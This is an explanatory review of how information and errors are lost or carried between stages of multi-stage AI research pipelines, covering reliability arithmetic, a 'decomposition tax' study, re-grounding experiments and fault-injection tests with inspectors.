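# Handoff failures in multi-stage AI research pipelines, and how to measure them

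## What is a handoff failure?

An AI research assistant does much of what a human researcher would do to answer a question. It looks for papers, reads them, sometimes runs experiments, writes up the results, answers criticism and revises. It works in stages, each with its own task, input and output. Anything a stage leaves for later stages, such as a source list, notes, a results file or a draft, is an artifact. A handoff occurs when one stage passes its output to the next, which works from what it receives. A handoff failure is an error that arises because a later stage loses, alters or does not act on something an earlier stage had right.

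These assistants run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Each stage may be a separate call to a model or a separate agent with its own instructions, and it may have access only to the text passed to it, not to the rest of the earlier work. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out multi-step work, describes a stage as a group of actions around an output or decision that later work needs. According to the survey, a handoff can confirm an input or authorise further work as well as make a file available. So when a drafting stage receives a source list, the handoff also implies that the sources are fit to use.

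The most common research assistant of this kind is the deep research agent, which searches the web over many steps and writes a long report with citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes the agent as repeatedly searching, fetching pages and adding them to a pool of evidence, then writing the report from that pool. The difficulty lies more in reconciling many sources than in finding one rare fact.

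Evidence about handoff failures comes from papers by human authors, general AI pipelines for tasks like bookkeeping or coding, and AI research assistants. A failure rate measured in one of these settings is weak evidence about the rate in another.

### One report, from search to revision

Suppose someone asks a deep research agent whether AI support improves breast-cancer screening. The agent's report in this example is invented, but the main trial in it, MASAI, is real. MASAI was a Swedish randomised trial that compared AI-supported reading of mammograms with the standard double reading.

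Searching produces a source list that includes the MASAI papers, and note-taking turns the list into notes. One note concerns interval cancers, which are detected between two screening rounds. According to the expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant. A careful note includes both the 12% figure and its lack of statistical significance. Drafting turns the notes into a draft with a citation for each claim, and review produces a list of comments on the draft. The reply stage answers the comments in a letter that contains commitments, which are explicit statements that the authors will change something. Revision uses the draft and the letter to produce the final report.

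Suppose the drafting stage writes that AI support reduced interval cancers by 12%, and cites the right paper. The search worked and the note was correct, but the drafting stage left out the note's words "not significant". This is a failure of citation support, because the cited source does not back the specific claim attached to it. Checking that the paper exists or that the link opens would not catch the error.

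If the search stage never finds the paper with the interval-cancer results, the report will cover only the number of cancers detected. This is a stage failure rather than a handoff failure. A stage failure is an error already present in a stage's output even though the stage received adequate input and used it correctly. The drafting stage correctly used the material it received, and a better handoff could not have supplied a paper that the search had missed.

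The same trial could also lead to misattribution, a subtler failure in which a stage attaches a real fact or number to the wrong source, experiment, metric or run. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that MASAI has produced three analyses with different populations and outcomes. The interim analysis covered the first 80,033 participants and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support against 5.1 without, a difference just short of significance (P = .052). The expert panel paper gives 6.4 against 5.0. If the notes file both pairs under "MASAI", the drafting stage can easily put 6.4 next to the interim sample size.

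Finally, suppose the reviewer asks which analysis the detection figure comes from. The response letter includes a promise to label it, but the revision stage polishes the paragraph without adding the label. Although the comment was fair and the reply was sensible, readers of the final report still can't tell which analysis produced the figure.

According to UT Austin lecture slides on coordinating agents, source links, qualifiers and open questions are among the first things that summaries lose, and only the conclusion is left by the second summary. This is teaching advice, not a measurement, but it matches the example closely because "not significant" is a qualifier and the identity of the analysis is a source link.

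The usual defence is provenance, the recorded link from a claim back to the source, file or run it came from. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) shows what can happen without it in a chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer agents, each of which receives only its predecessor's text. The researcher agent gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst agent then uses the wrong figure to compute an 8.3% yearly increase, and its arithmetic is correct. The mistake began as a stage failure, but without a link to the accounts, no later agent can catch it by checking the source.

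### Where an error begins and where it shows

To classify an error, an investigator has to look at what each stage received as well as what it produced. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of whether language models can build AI agents, does this for one kind of detail. A coordinating agent delegates coding to a sub-agent. The sub-agent starts a new conversation at each call and receives only what the coordinator writes into it, though files in the workspace persist. In one case, the program under construction had to read a field named "file_data". That name never reached the sub-agent, which guessed "content", "data" and "b64", and the finished program never read the contract it was supposed to review.

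The benchmark classifies such a failure as an elicitation gap if the coordinator never obtained the name, a hand-off loss if the coordinator had the name but left it out of every call, and an implementation error if the sub-agent received the name and still failed. A failure also counts as an implementation error if the name arrives only after the sub-agent has written the code, so the benchmark's rate of hand-off losses is a lower bound.

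This is narrower than the definition at the start, which also covers a receiving stage that has the right information but garbles it or fails to use it. The wider definition suits research better because it includes cases where the sender omitted nothing but correct information still didn't reach the reader, such as when a draft drops "not significant" from a complete note. However, it also makes handoff failures harder to distinguish from ordinary bad work by the receiving stage, and two studies that draw the line differently will report different rates for the same system.

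The stage where a pipeline stops is a poor guide to where the failure began. In *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), a report on an automated research system, 11 of 13 invalid runs in one set failed at the paper-drafting stage, which does not produce a paper unless earlier stages have supplied a usable result. Missing software packages, datasets that would not load and experimental designs too ambitious for the budget had caused the failures earlier in the pipeline. Counting failures by stopping point would wrongly attribute all 11 to drafting.

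### The claim that handoffs matter most

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field through June 2026, makes the strongest statement about handoffs in AI research. It divides research into eight stages in four phases. Creation covers idea generation, literature review, coding and experiments, and tables and figures. Writing is a single stage. Validation covers peer review, then rebuttal and revision. Dissemination, also a single stage, turns the paper into posters, slides, videos and posts. Work can return to an earlier stage, for example when a reviewer's objection calls for new experiments.

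According to the survey, the most important failure mode in systems that run through several of these stages is "not isolated stage failure, but unverified handoff". It gives three examples: a system retrieves the right paper but cites it incorrectly, runs an experiment but summarises it inaccurately, or promises a revision without making it. All three are handoff failures in the sense used above, but not every item on the survey's longer list is.

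| Passage between stages | What goes wrong, according to Kong and colleagues | Kind of failure under the definitions above |
|---|---|---|
| Idea to experiment | A promising idea weakens once someone implements it | Usually a stage failure: the idea was weak already |
| Method to code | The code runs but implements the wrong algorithm | Handoff failure if the method description was right and complete |
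| Literature review to writing | The text misrepresents the retrieved evidence | Handoff failure |
| Experiment to writing | The claims are stronger than the data | Handoff failure |
| Manuscript to review | The review is coherent but lenient | Stage failure |
| Rebuttal to revision | The promised changes do not appear | Handoff failure |
| Paper to public summary | The summary simplifies beyond the evidence | Handoff failure |

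The mixture comes from the word "unverified", because a weak idea that passes unchecked into an experiment counts as an unverified handoff even though nothing changed in transit. So the ranking can mean either that most errors arise in transit, or that errors of any origin cause damage because nobody checks the artifact at the handoff. A second survey, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), lends some support to the second reading, though it gives little evidence about where the errors come from. It finds that agents can often produce a research artifact before the field has a reliable way to judge it, and that the stages with the most autonomous activity do not always have the soundest checks.

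Kong and colleagues assert their ranking without counting failures of either kind. They also report that no benchmark yet evaluates the full chain from idea to dissemination while keeping the artifacts traceable. Whether errors concentrate at the transitions is a separate empirical question.

Counting these failures would mean grading thousands of claims, and researchers increasingly give that work to an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs. The judge makes mistakes, which matter most when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 citations fail to support their claims, a judge that catches 90% of the bad citations and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will flag 45 bad citations and about 48 good ones. The measured failure rate is then about 9% instead of the true 5%, and more than half of the flags are false.

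*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to correct for a judge's errors. People label a smaller calibration set that the judge also grades. Researchers use this set to estimate the judge's two error rates, then use those rates to correct the headline figure and calculate a confidence interval for it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration across several models without justification, because the judge may be more accurate on some models than on others. When two systems are nearly tied, a modest remaining bias can reverse their ranking.

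### The arithmetic of a chain

Simple arithmetic shows why a chain of good stages can still give poor results. Suppose each of five stages does its job correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent and no later stage repairs them, the chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

The six-stage screening report would come to about 74%. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) states that this formula requires each step to fail independently and the final answer to be correct if and only if every step is correct.

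Nothing in that product stands for the handoffs. A fuller version gives each one a survival term *q*, the probability that what one stage had right reaches the next and gets used. Five stages have four handoffs, so

overall success = (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅) × (q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄).

Each *p* now has to be the probability of a correct result given that the input arrived intact, or the same error is counted twice. If every term is 95%, the probability of success falls from 77% to 63%.

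*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) develops a model of this form. It measures the loss at each handoff on a logarithmic scale as *h*, so *q* equals e^(−h). For a task of *L* steps with handoffs between consecutive steps, success cannot exceed e^(−(L−1)h), however good the steps are. The paper's illustrative value of *h*, 0.02, means that 98% survives each handoff, which would lower the five-stage pipeline's success rate from 77% to 71%. On a bookkeeping task, the paper measured *h* at about 0.036, with an interval that includes zero.

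Real pipelines violate most of these assumptions, most obviously independence, and the violations don't all push the success rate in the same direction. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that when a model misreads a constraint early on, everything that depends on the constraint tends to fail together. It treats the product of the stage success rates as an "intuition pump" and says the true rate could be higher or lower, though it can be much further above the product than below it. Suppose each of the five stages fails on 5% of questions. The pipeline succeeds 95% of the time if all the failures fall on the same hard questions, and 75% of the time if no two stages fail on the same question. The 77% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case.

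The result can drop below 75% only if the 95% figures were too high, for instance because testers gave each stage cleaner inputs than it gets in the pipeline. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives reason to worry about this, since it describes "self-conditioning", in which a model that sees its own past errors makes more of them. However, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that the same line of work found that the effect disappears when models reason at length before answering.

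Stages also differ in reliability. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), most unrecoverable pipeline failures began with a flawed plan in the first step. GPT-4o introduced planning errors in about 11% of cases on one test and 40% on another, so *p* can vary by task even for a single stage.

Handoffs to outside systems can also fail. *GraphFlow* (2026) measured a clinical workflow in which creating an order in a health-record system succeeded in 97.08% of attempts. If failures were independent, five such calls would all succeed about 86% of the time. The actual rate may differ because one outage can stop several calls at once, and a retry or a member of staff can rescue a failed call.

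Repair changes the formula itself. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a company's study of its own product, replaces *p* with

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr,

where *c* is the share of errors that a check catches, *r* the share of those it fixes, *f* the share of correct steps it wrongly flags, and *b* the share of those it then damages. A check that catches half the errors, fixes half of what it catches and damages nothing would lift the five-stage pipeline from 77% to about 83%. At 95% reliability, however, correct steps outnumber wrong ones by nineteen to one. If the same check spoiled more than about 1.3% of the correct steps, the pipeline would do better without it.

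In the formula with handoff terms, every handoff can only lose something. Anchan and Sen show that this makes fewer stages always better only if a model's accuracy does not depend on how much material is in its context. Where accuracy falls as the context grows, a new agent given a short note can do better than one continuing a long conversation, and on a long enough task this gain can exceed the loss at the handoff.

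An all-or-nothing standard of success suits research reports least of all. One wrong digit ruins a ledger's balance, but a report with forty claims and one bad citation is still mostly sound, and how much that citation matters depends on whether the conclusion relies on it. The 77% is the chance of a run with no errors, which is a stricter standard than most readers apply, and it doesn't identify which claim is wrong.

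## How much accuracy is lost between stages when nothing else goes wrong?

The survival term *q* in the chain formula is hard to isolate. A pipeline that scores worse than a single call to the same model may be losing information at its handoffs, but it also uses different prompts and makes more calls. To separate these effects, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, kept the model, stages, prompts and output budget fixed and varied only whether later stages could read the original problem. They planted no errors, which would have tested recovery instead, so the experiment measures the accuracy lost at handoffs in normal operation.

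### One pipeline, with and without the problem

The main pipeline has four stages, each a single call to a language model. The first reads a mathematics problem and lists the quantities and the question. A later stage writes the arithmetic expressions, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In the strict version, each stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output, and its prompt states that the original problem is not available. The other version uses re-grounding, which means that each stage receives the original problem again in addition to the previous stage's message. Bu and colleagues call the difference between the two the decomposition tax:

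tax = accuracy with the problem visible − accuracy without it.

Each model also received the whole problem in a single call, as a reference point. The table shows the results for four models on 200 problems from MATH-500, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

| Model | Strict pipeline | Re-grounded pipeline | Tax (points) | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 40.5 | 79.5% |
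| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 37.0 | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 22.5 | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 | 71.0% |

The accuracy loss for gemma-3-12B is the largest in the study's main set of tests. The model solves 30 of the 200 problems (15%) in the strict pipeline, 111 (55.5%) with re-grounding and 159 (79.5%) in a single call. Re-grounding recovers 40.5 of the 64.5 points between the strict pipeline and the single call, or 63%. Splitting the work still loses the other 24 points, even with access to the problem. If the re-grounded version stands in for a pipeline with lossless handoffs, the three handoffs together preserve 15.0/55.5, or 27%, of its successes. If all three are equally lossy, *q* is about 0.65 per handoff, far below the 0.95 in the earlier arithmetic.

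The other three rows show the newest models in the study. For gemma-4-12B, the re-grounded pipeline scores within 4.5 points of the single call, so nearly all the accuracy this model loses in the strict pipeline comes from not having access to the problem.

Bu and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on MATH-500 and on GSM-Hard, a harder version of a set of school word problems. They ran the main pipeline on only 20 of them, because one model's context window was too short for the common output budget. The tax was distinguishable from zero for 17 of the 20 on MATH-500 and 16 on GSM-Hard. A single comparison on 200 problems can detect only differences of about 5.5 points or more, so the remaining models may have a small tax or none. Of the 118 main tests, 70 stayed significant after a standard correction for multiple testing and 54 after a stricter one.

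Re-grounding also makes the prompt longer, which might improve accuracy regardless of content. To test this, Bu and colleagues blanked out all but at most one of the problem's words, keeping the layout and word count. Accuracy on the three models they tried changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points, so length alone did not help, at least on GSM-Hard. They did not run this control on MATH-500, where the tax is largest. They also did not give the strict pipeline the same number of extra tokens for something useful, such as a second attempt, so some of the tax might be recoverable in other ways.

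The tax does not appear to come from how answers were sampled or from unreadable answers. When the researchers sampled answers at random 20 times instead of always taking the model's most likely output, the average tax for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 was 39.2 points, up from 38.0. The scoring software could read at least 95.5% of final answers in every MATH-500 run at the standard budget.

Access to half of the problem's words recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, although the researchers had predicted at least 30%. Access to three quarters of the words recovered 40%, 31% and 15% of the loss on the three models tested. This may be because a mathematics problem is often unsolvable with one condition missing. Research notes would probably lose their value more gradually as findings went missing.

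### What the message leaves out

The accuracy loss depends heavily on what the sending stage is instructed to include in its message. Bu and colleagues distinguish condensing messages, which give "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", from preserving messages, which also keep the relationships between the quantities. The mean loss was 15.2 points over 76 tests with a condensing message and 3.9 points over 42 tests with a preserving one.

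A handoff can lose accuracy even when every number passed on is correct. In an invented problem, one pump fills a 240-litre tank in 6 hours, another empties it in 10, and the question is how long the tank takes to fill with both running. A condensing stage might pass on "240 litres, 6 hours, 10 hours; time to fill?" A later stage that assumes both pumps add water will compute 240/(40 + 24) = 3.75 hours, when the correct answer is 240/(40 − 24) = 15 hours. The later stage's arithmetic is correct, and nothing in the list would reveal the mistake.

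The comparison of 15.2 with 3.9 is not a clean one, because the condensing messages were also lists and the preserving ones prose. A smaller experiment varied the two separately in a three-stage pipeline. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, the tax in points was:

| What the first stage passes on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

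Condensing increased the accuracy loss by 7 points in prose and 29.5 points in a list. Prose may preserve some relationships even when the instruction doesn't ask for them, because a sentence about two pumps needs verbs to connect them. On average over nine models, condensing added 6.3 points to the loss and the list format added 5.2.

The simplest remedy in the study was to tell a list-writing stage to include "every relationship stated between them", which reduced the accuracy loss for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. For gemma-3-12B, the loss fell from 36.5 points to 7.0. The size of this benefit depends on the surrounding wording, however. Removing the mathematical vocabulary from the three-stage prompts reduced the loss from the condensing list by between 11.5 and 35 points for each of the seven models that had a loss to begin with. The instruction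 to extract "numerical quantities" seems to have caused much of the loss in that pipeline. In a four-stage version, the loss remained for four of five models after the same rewording.

### Where to show the problem again

Bu and colleagues tested which later stage should reread the problem when the context budget allows only one to do so. In their pipeline, the first handoff carried a full restatement and the second a condensed list. Having the stage after the condensed list reread the problem worked better than having the stage before it do so, on all seven models and both benchmarks, even though everything downstream depends on the earlier stage.

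For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every stage recovered 25.0 points of accuracy. Re-grounding only the stage after the lossy handoff recovered 23.5 points, while re-grounding only the stage before it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. This earlier repair was worse than no repair for all seven models on MATH-500, by 0.5 to 7 points, and for three of the seven on GSM-Hard. Repairing the earlier stage doesn't help much because that stage already had a good restatement and was still instructed to send a condensed list.

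In a pipeline where the first handoff was the lossy one, re-grounding a stage by giving it the problem again helped about equally at the two later stages tested. The researchers had expected it to help more at the stage nearest the loss. The evidence therefore supports restating the problem somewhere after the lossy handoff, but it doesn't show which later stage is best.

### Predictions that failed

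Bu and colleagues proposed a rule for predicting, from the prompts alone, which stage would lose accuracy when given a condensed message. Under this rule, a stage told to output only expressions would lose accuracy, while a stage allowed to reason step by step would reconstruct what it needed. They fixed the predictions and the scoring before running two new pipelines, one of which contained both kinds of stage, each receiving the same kind of condensed list. In that pipeline, re-grounding helped the reasoning stage more than the restricted stage on all four models, the reverse of the prediction. For gemma-3-12B, the gains were 46 points for the reasoning stage and 9 for the restricted stage. Of the four predictions that could decide between this rule and a simpler rival, three failed and the fourth could not be scored.

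The loss may appear wherever the pipeline does its substantive reasoning. The study design can't confirm this, because the stage that did most of the reasoning was also the one allowed to reason freely.

Two other predictions failed. The researchers expected the tax in preserving pipelines to be within 2 points of zero, but Qwen3-4B lost 34 points in such a pipeline on MATH-500. They also expected the tax to have the same causes in older and newer models. In the four-stage experiment, however, gemma-4-12B's tax depended mostly on whether the receiving stage could reason (14.3 points) and hardly at all on the message (1.3 points), the opposite of its predecessor's pattern.

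The study's history also affects how much to trust its explanations. Bu and colleagues first registered it as a test of software that would read a pipeline's prompts and choose which stages to re-ground. They withdrew their seven predictions about that software without formally scoring them, and they say the data contradict five. They also decided how to group the tests for statistical correction only during the project. None of this casts doubt on a 40-point difference between two versions of one pipeline. But because no rule in the study reliably predicts which handoff loses the most accuracy, a builder should find it by re-grounding one stage at a time and measuring the gain.

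### When a shorter context is worth a handoff

Even when every stage could see the problem, the main pipeline beat a single call in only 17 of 104 comparisons. Tran and Kiela (2026) explain in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* why this is expected. A model with the full context can write the message that a pipeline stage would have sent, then do whatever the next stage would have done with it. The best possible decision from the full context is therefore at least as good as the best possible decision from the message. This is the data processing inequality from information theory.

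The experiments gave a single agent and a sequential pipeline the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that require facts from several documents. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% accuracy and the pipeline 37.6% across four models and two question sets. With 100 tokens, the pipeline averaged 36.4% and the single agent 29.0%, but the models produced no useful reasoning in either design at that budget.

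The inequality concerns the best possible use of a context, and language models often use long contexts badly. Anchan and Sen build their model on this gap. All losses are on the same logarithmic scale as *h* in the chain formula, so those from successive steps add up. For a block of steps, the handoff tax is

*h* = (loss starting from the note − loss starting from the full history) + (extra loss caused by the history's greater length).

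The last term corrects for the benefit of a shorter context. Without it, a bad note could look harmless because it was short.

In Anchan and Sen's bookkeeping task, an agent that continued from its full history got 5.2% of the next steps wrong, while one that started from a note of about 180 tokens got 2.0% wrong. Over the 4.4 graded steps in an average block, the loss was about 0.146 lower with the note. But from separate runs of a single agent, Anchan and Sen estimated that the longer context alone should add 0.172, so the note itself added 0.026 to the loss. Occasional notes that carried the account balance forward wrongly added another 0.010, which gives the total of 0.036 reported earlier.

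The other half of the model is the attention tax, the extra loss at each step from working in a long context instead of a fresh one. Suppose each token of context adds a loss of *λ*, each step adds *k* tokens, and a note is *s* tokens long. At step *t* the single agent carries *k*(*t* − 1) − *s* more tokens than a new agent would. Over *L* steps the attention taxes add up to (*L* − 1)(*λkL*/2 − *λs*), while handing off after every step costs (*L* − 1)*h*. Splitting the work therefore wins when

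*L* > 2(*h* + *λs*)/(*λk*).

With the paper's illustrative values (*h* = 0.02, *λ* = 0.000005, *k* = 400, *s* = 300), the threshold is 21.5, so a chain does better than one agent only on ledgers of 22 or more transactions. Handing off after every transaction is too frequent on long ledgers, where the best block length is roughly the square root of 2*h*/(*λk*), or between four and five transactions per agent.

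Anchan and Sen then tested the model with gpt-oss-20b. The single agent's error rate per step rose from 2.7% with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% beyond 36,000. From this curve and the measured handoff tax, they predicted that agents handling five transactions each would overtake a single agent at a depth of about 10. The chain did win at all three depths they ran:

| Transactions | Single agent, correct final balance | Chain of agents, correct final balance |
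|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

This is good evidence that splitting long tasks can help, but weak evidence about how long a task must be before it does. The uncertainty range for that length is 6 to 27 transactions, and no task tested had fewer than 20.

Bu and colleagues' tax instead compares two pipelines to measure how much rereading a short problem helps, with no correction for context length. Their worst case, a *q* of 0.65, converts roughly to an *h* of about 0.44 per handoff, about twelve times the estimate for the ledger. The ledger notes had to contain the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, which is close to everything the next agent needed, while the first stage of the mathematics pipeline passed on a list of numbers and a question.

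### Beyond small models and mathematics problems

The 40-point figure comes from small open models solving mathematics problems in pipelines that pass one message per handoff, and each of these conditions probably affects it. Bu and colleagues found a smaller loss in all four comparisons on LastLetter, a non-mathematical task with checkable answers. In one comparison, the loss was 7.5 points, compared with 27 on MATH-500. They had usable pairs for only two models, so they treat this only as a sign of the effect's direction. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues on four question-answering tasks, in which accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.8% when the model answered each subquestion in a fresh context, although the number of calls also changed.

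*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides better evidence for stronger models. Liu tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds with its whole history, or a chain of eight agents played one round each, with each leaving its successor a note of at most 300 characters. A note of that length can hold enough information, since every model scored at least 4.6 out of 5 when given one written by the world's designer. All six models still learned less in the chain. In the last four rounds, GPT-6 Astra reached the goal 65% of the time in the chain and 82% as a single agent.

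Liu then separated the possible causes, using the ten worlds where each model lost the most accuracy. Changing the agent caused no measurable loss if the new agent received the complete record, but compressing the record once caused some. For the two strongest models, most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record instead, notes of the same length recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

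More elaborate instructions to the writer made little difference in these worlds, which seems to contradict the success of the relationships clause. This is probably because the two writers had different information. The first stage in the mathematics pipeline had the relationships in front of it but left them out because it was prompted for something else. An agent in Liu's chain often had not yet worked out the rule, so no instruction could make it report the rule. A research note-taker can fail in either way, by omitting a qualifier that is plainly in the paper or by dropping a detail whose importance becomes clear only when a later source contradicts it.

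Business-style workflows show a similar decline. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether workflow constraints survive handoffs between agents, and found that 66.7% survived a light summary, 35.0% a normal handoff and 24.2% a compressed one. The harsher procedures also simulated more handoffs, so these figures, unlike Liu's, cannot separate the effects of heavy compression from those of repeated compression.

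Passing less context between stages does not always reduce quality. *Agent Capsules* (2026) tested giving agents only the previous output instead of all earlier outputs, in two pipelines running Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a scale from 0 to 1, quality rose by 0.033 in a due-diligence pipeline and fell by 0.029 in a code-review pipeline. The smallest difference the test could detect was 0.030, so there was little or no change. Dropping old messages may be harmless when the latest one contains the information the agent needs or the agent can retrieve it with tools.

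In many research assistants, later agents can look up earlier material. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines MS-Agent, a research system whose search agents write evidence notes, each with an identifier and a list of source addresses. Later agents cite the notes by identifier. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that develops research proposals, the coordinating agent can read every intermediate file, and the report writer can search the papers again. These designs are closer to the re-grounded pipeline than to the strict one if the later agents actually reopen the material.

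Reopening earlier work takes effort that a measure of accuracy can miss. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that took over interrupted work with the code still available. Without notes from the earlier agent, some mainly spent more effort, repeating tests and working out what that agent had intended. Others failed to finish the task correctly.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the nearest figure for research assistants themselves in *DRBench Pro*. They ran seven models in one research framework on 24 questions, and graded both the retrieved material and the final report against the same list of relevant points. Of the points that the retrieved material covered fully, 47.0% were no longer fully covered in the report. The best model kept full coverage of 65.6% of these points, and the worst kept 36.4%. Models kept points directly linked to the main topic much more often than points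 three links away, and every model kept less than half of the latter.

That 47.0% doesn't measure the accuracy lost by splitting the work into stages. A report of one or two thousand words has to leave out most of the material read for it, and some of those omissions were surely good editing. A report can also omit half of what the search found and still be accurate in every sentence. Separating loss from selection would require running the same drafting stage twice, once with its usual input and once with all the retrieved material as well.

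## What happens to an error once it has been passed on?

Pipelines lose correct information and also pass on errors, which a later stage may catch, repeat or build on. An error that later stages only repeat is still a stage failure, but the claim that unverified handoffs are the main danger in AI research depends partly on how often this happens.

Researchers study this with fault injection. They plant a known error in a pipeline and see whether later stages catch it, keep it or spread it. The advantage over collecting natural errors is that the researcher knows where the error entered and what the correct value was.

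### A wrong answer at the first stage

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted a fault in a four-stage pipeline for school mathematics problems, much like the one used to measure the decomposition tax. In all 120 problems, they put a bogus intermediate step and a wrong final answer in the first stage's message. In the strict version of the pipeline, later stages again receive only their predecessor's message.

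The pipeline also fails on many problems without any planted fault, so each faulted run needs a fault-free run of the same pipeline for comparison. Retention is the ratio of the two:

retention = accuracy with the fault ÷ accuracy of the same pipeline without it.

A retention of 1 means that the fault caused no loss. The researchers then varied re-derivability, the extent to which a stage can rebuild what it needs from the original problem. They did this by re-grounding one, two or all three of the later stages, which means letting them see the original problem, starting with the stage that receives the faulty message. The table compares the strict pipeline with the one in which all three later stages could see the problem.

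| Model | Strict: accuracy without → with fault | Retention | Re-grounded: accuracy without → with fault | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% → 20.8% | 0.368 | 86.7% → 60.0% | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% → 20.0% | 0.289 | 80.8% → 57.5% | 0.711 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% → 19.2% | 0.230 | 82.5% → 58.3% | 0.707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% → 13.3% | 0.667 | 38.3% → 36.7% | 0.957 |

With Qwen3-14B, the strict pipeline solved 68 problems without the fault and 25 with it. The re-grounded pipeline solved 104 without the fault and 72 with it. Each version's retention needs to be calculated from its own fault-free result, because dividing 72 by the strict pipeline's 68 would give 1.06 and wrongly suggest that the fault had improved the pipeline.

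That comparison also shows that most of Qwen3-14B's improvement came from undoing the decomposition tax rather than from correcting the fault. Re-grounding raised its accuracy by 39.2 points with the fault and by 30.0 points without it, and the difference could be due to chance. Phi-4 gives clearer evidence of recovery from an error, because re-grounding raised its accuracy by 39.2 points with the fault and slightly lowered it without the fault. A three-stage version of the pipeline also gives clearer evidence, because re-grounding raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 43.3 points with the fault and did not raise it without the fault.

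Llama-3.1-8B is an exception, with the highest retention in the table only because it had so little accuracy to lose. Its strict pipeline solved just 20.0% of problems without the fault, and the drop to 13.3% with the fault was too small to distinguish from no effect. A single call to the same model solved 51.7%, more than any version of its four-stage pipeline in the table. Its high retention therefore doesn't show how well it recovers from errors.

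Most of the rise in retention came from re-grounding the stage directly after the fault. For Qwen3-14B, this raised retention from 0.368 to 0.762 and used about 60 extra tokens per problem, in a pipeline that used about 918. Re-grounding a second stage raised accuracy from about 53% to 60% with the fault and from 70% to 87% without it. Retention, which is accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it, fell because the fault-free pipeline improved more. Bu and colleagues conclude that re-grounding further stages does not help, but this is true only of retention.

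The benefit of passing on the problem came from its content rather than the extra text. With every word of the problem blanked out, Qwen3-14B scored 22% of what the fully re-grounded pipeline achieved without the fault. This rose to 43% with half of the words visible and 69% with all of them. Passing on the full message history instead of the problem did not help, because the history included the faulty message. Qwen3-14B solved 26 faulted problems with the history and 25 without it.

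### Seeing the problem and using it

A stage may follow a wrong answer it receives even when it can work out the right one. Phi-4 scored 58.3% when every later stage could see both the problem and the faulty message. When the researchers replaced that message with meaningless filler of the same length, it scored 82.5%, about the same as with no fault, so the wrong answer had evidently influenced stages that had enough information to reject it. Qwen3-14B scored lower with the filler (40.8%) than with the faulty message (60.0%), perhaps because the rest of the message was still useful.

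The same fault did even more damage in a set of 120 grid-navigation puzzles. Phi-4 solved all of them without the fault, 3.3% with it, and 5.8% when the fault was present but every later stage could see the puzzle. In a set of logic puzzles, by contrast, the same access raised its accuracy from 30.0% to 92.5%. Seeing the original problem therefore makes recovery possible but doesn't guarantee it. A later stage may fail to recover because it can't solve the whole problem, or because it just continues from the message it received.

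A common remedy is to add an inspector, an agent whose job is to find and fix errors. Bu and colleagues compared an inspector that could see only the pipeline's messages with one that could also see the problem. The table shows accuracy with the fault present, alongside the accuracy of a single fault-free call to the same model.

| Model | No inspector | Blind inspector | Inspector with the problem | Single call, no fault |
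|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% | 51.7% |

On both Qwen models, the blind inspector did not change the outcome of a single problem. In pipelines with no planted fault, it lowered accuracy by 19.2 points on Phi-4 and 13.3 points on Llama. The inspector that could see the problem raised accuracy by 28 to 61 points over having no inspector. However, its scores were close to those of a single call on three of the four models, so it may have been solving the problems afresh rather than finding the mistake. In that case, the four earlier stages contributed little.

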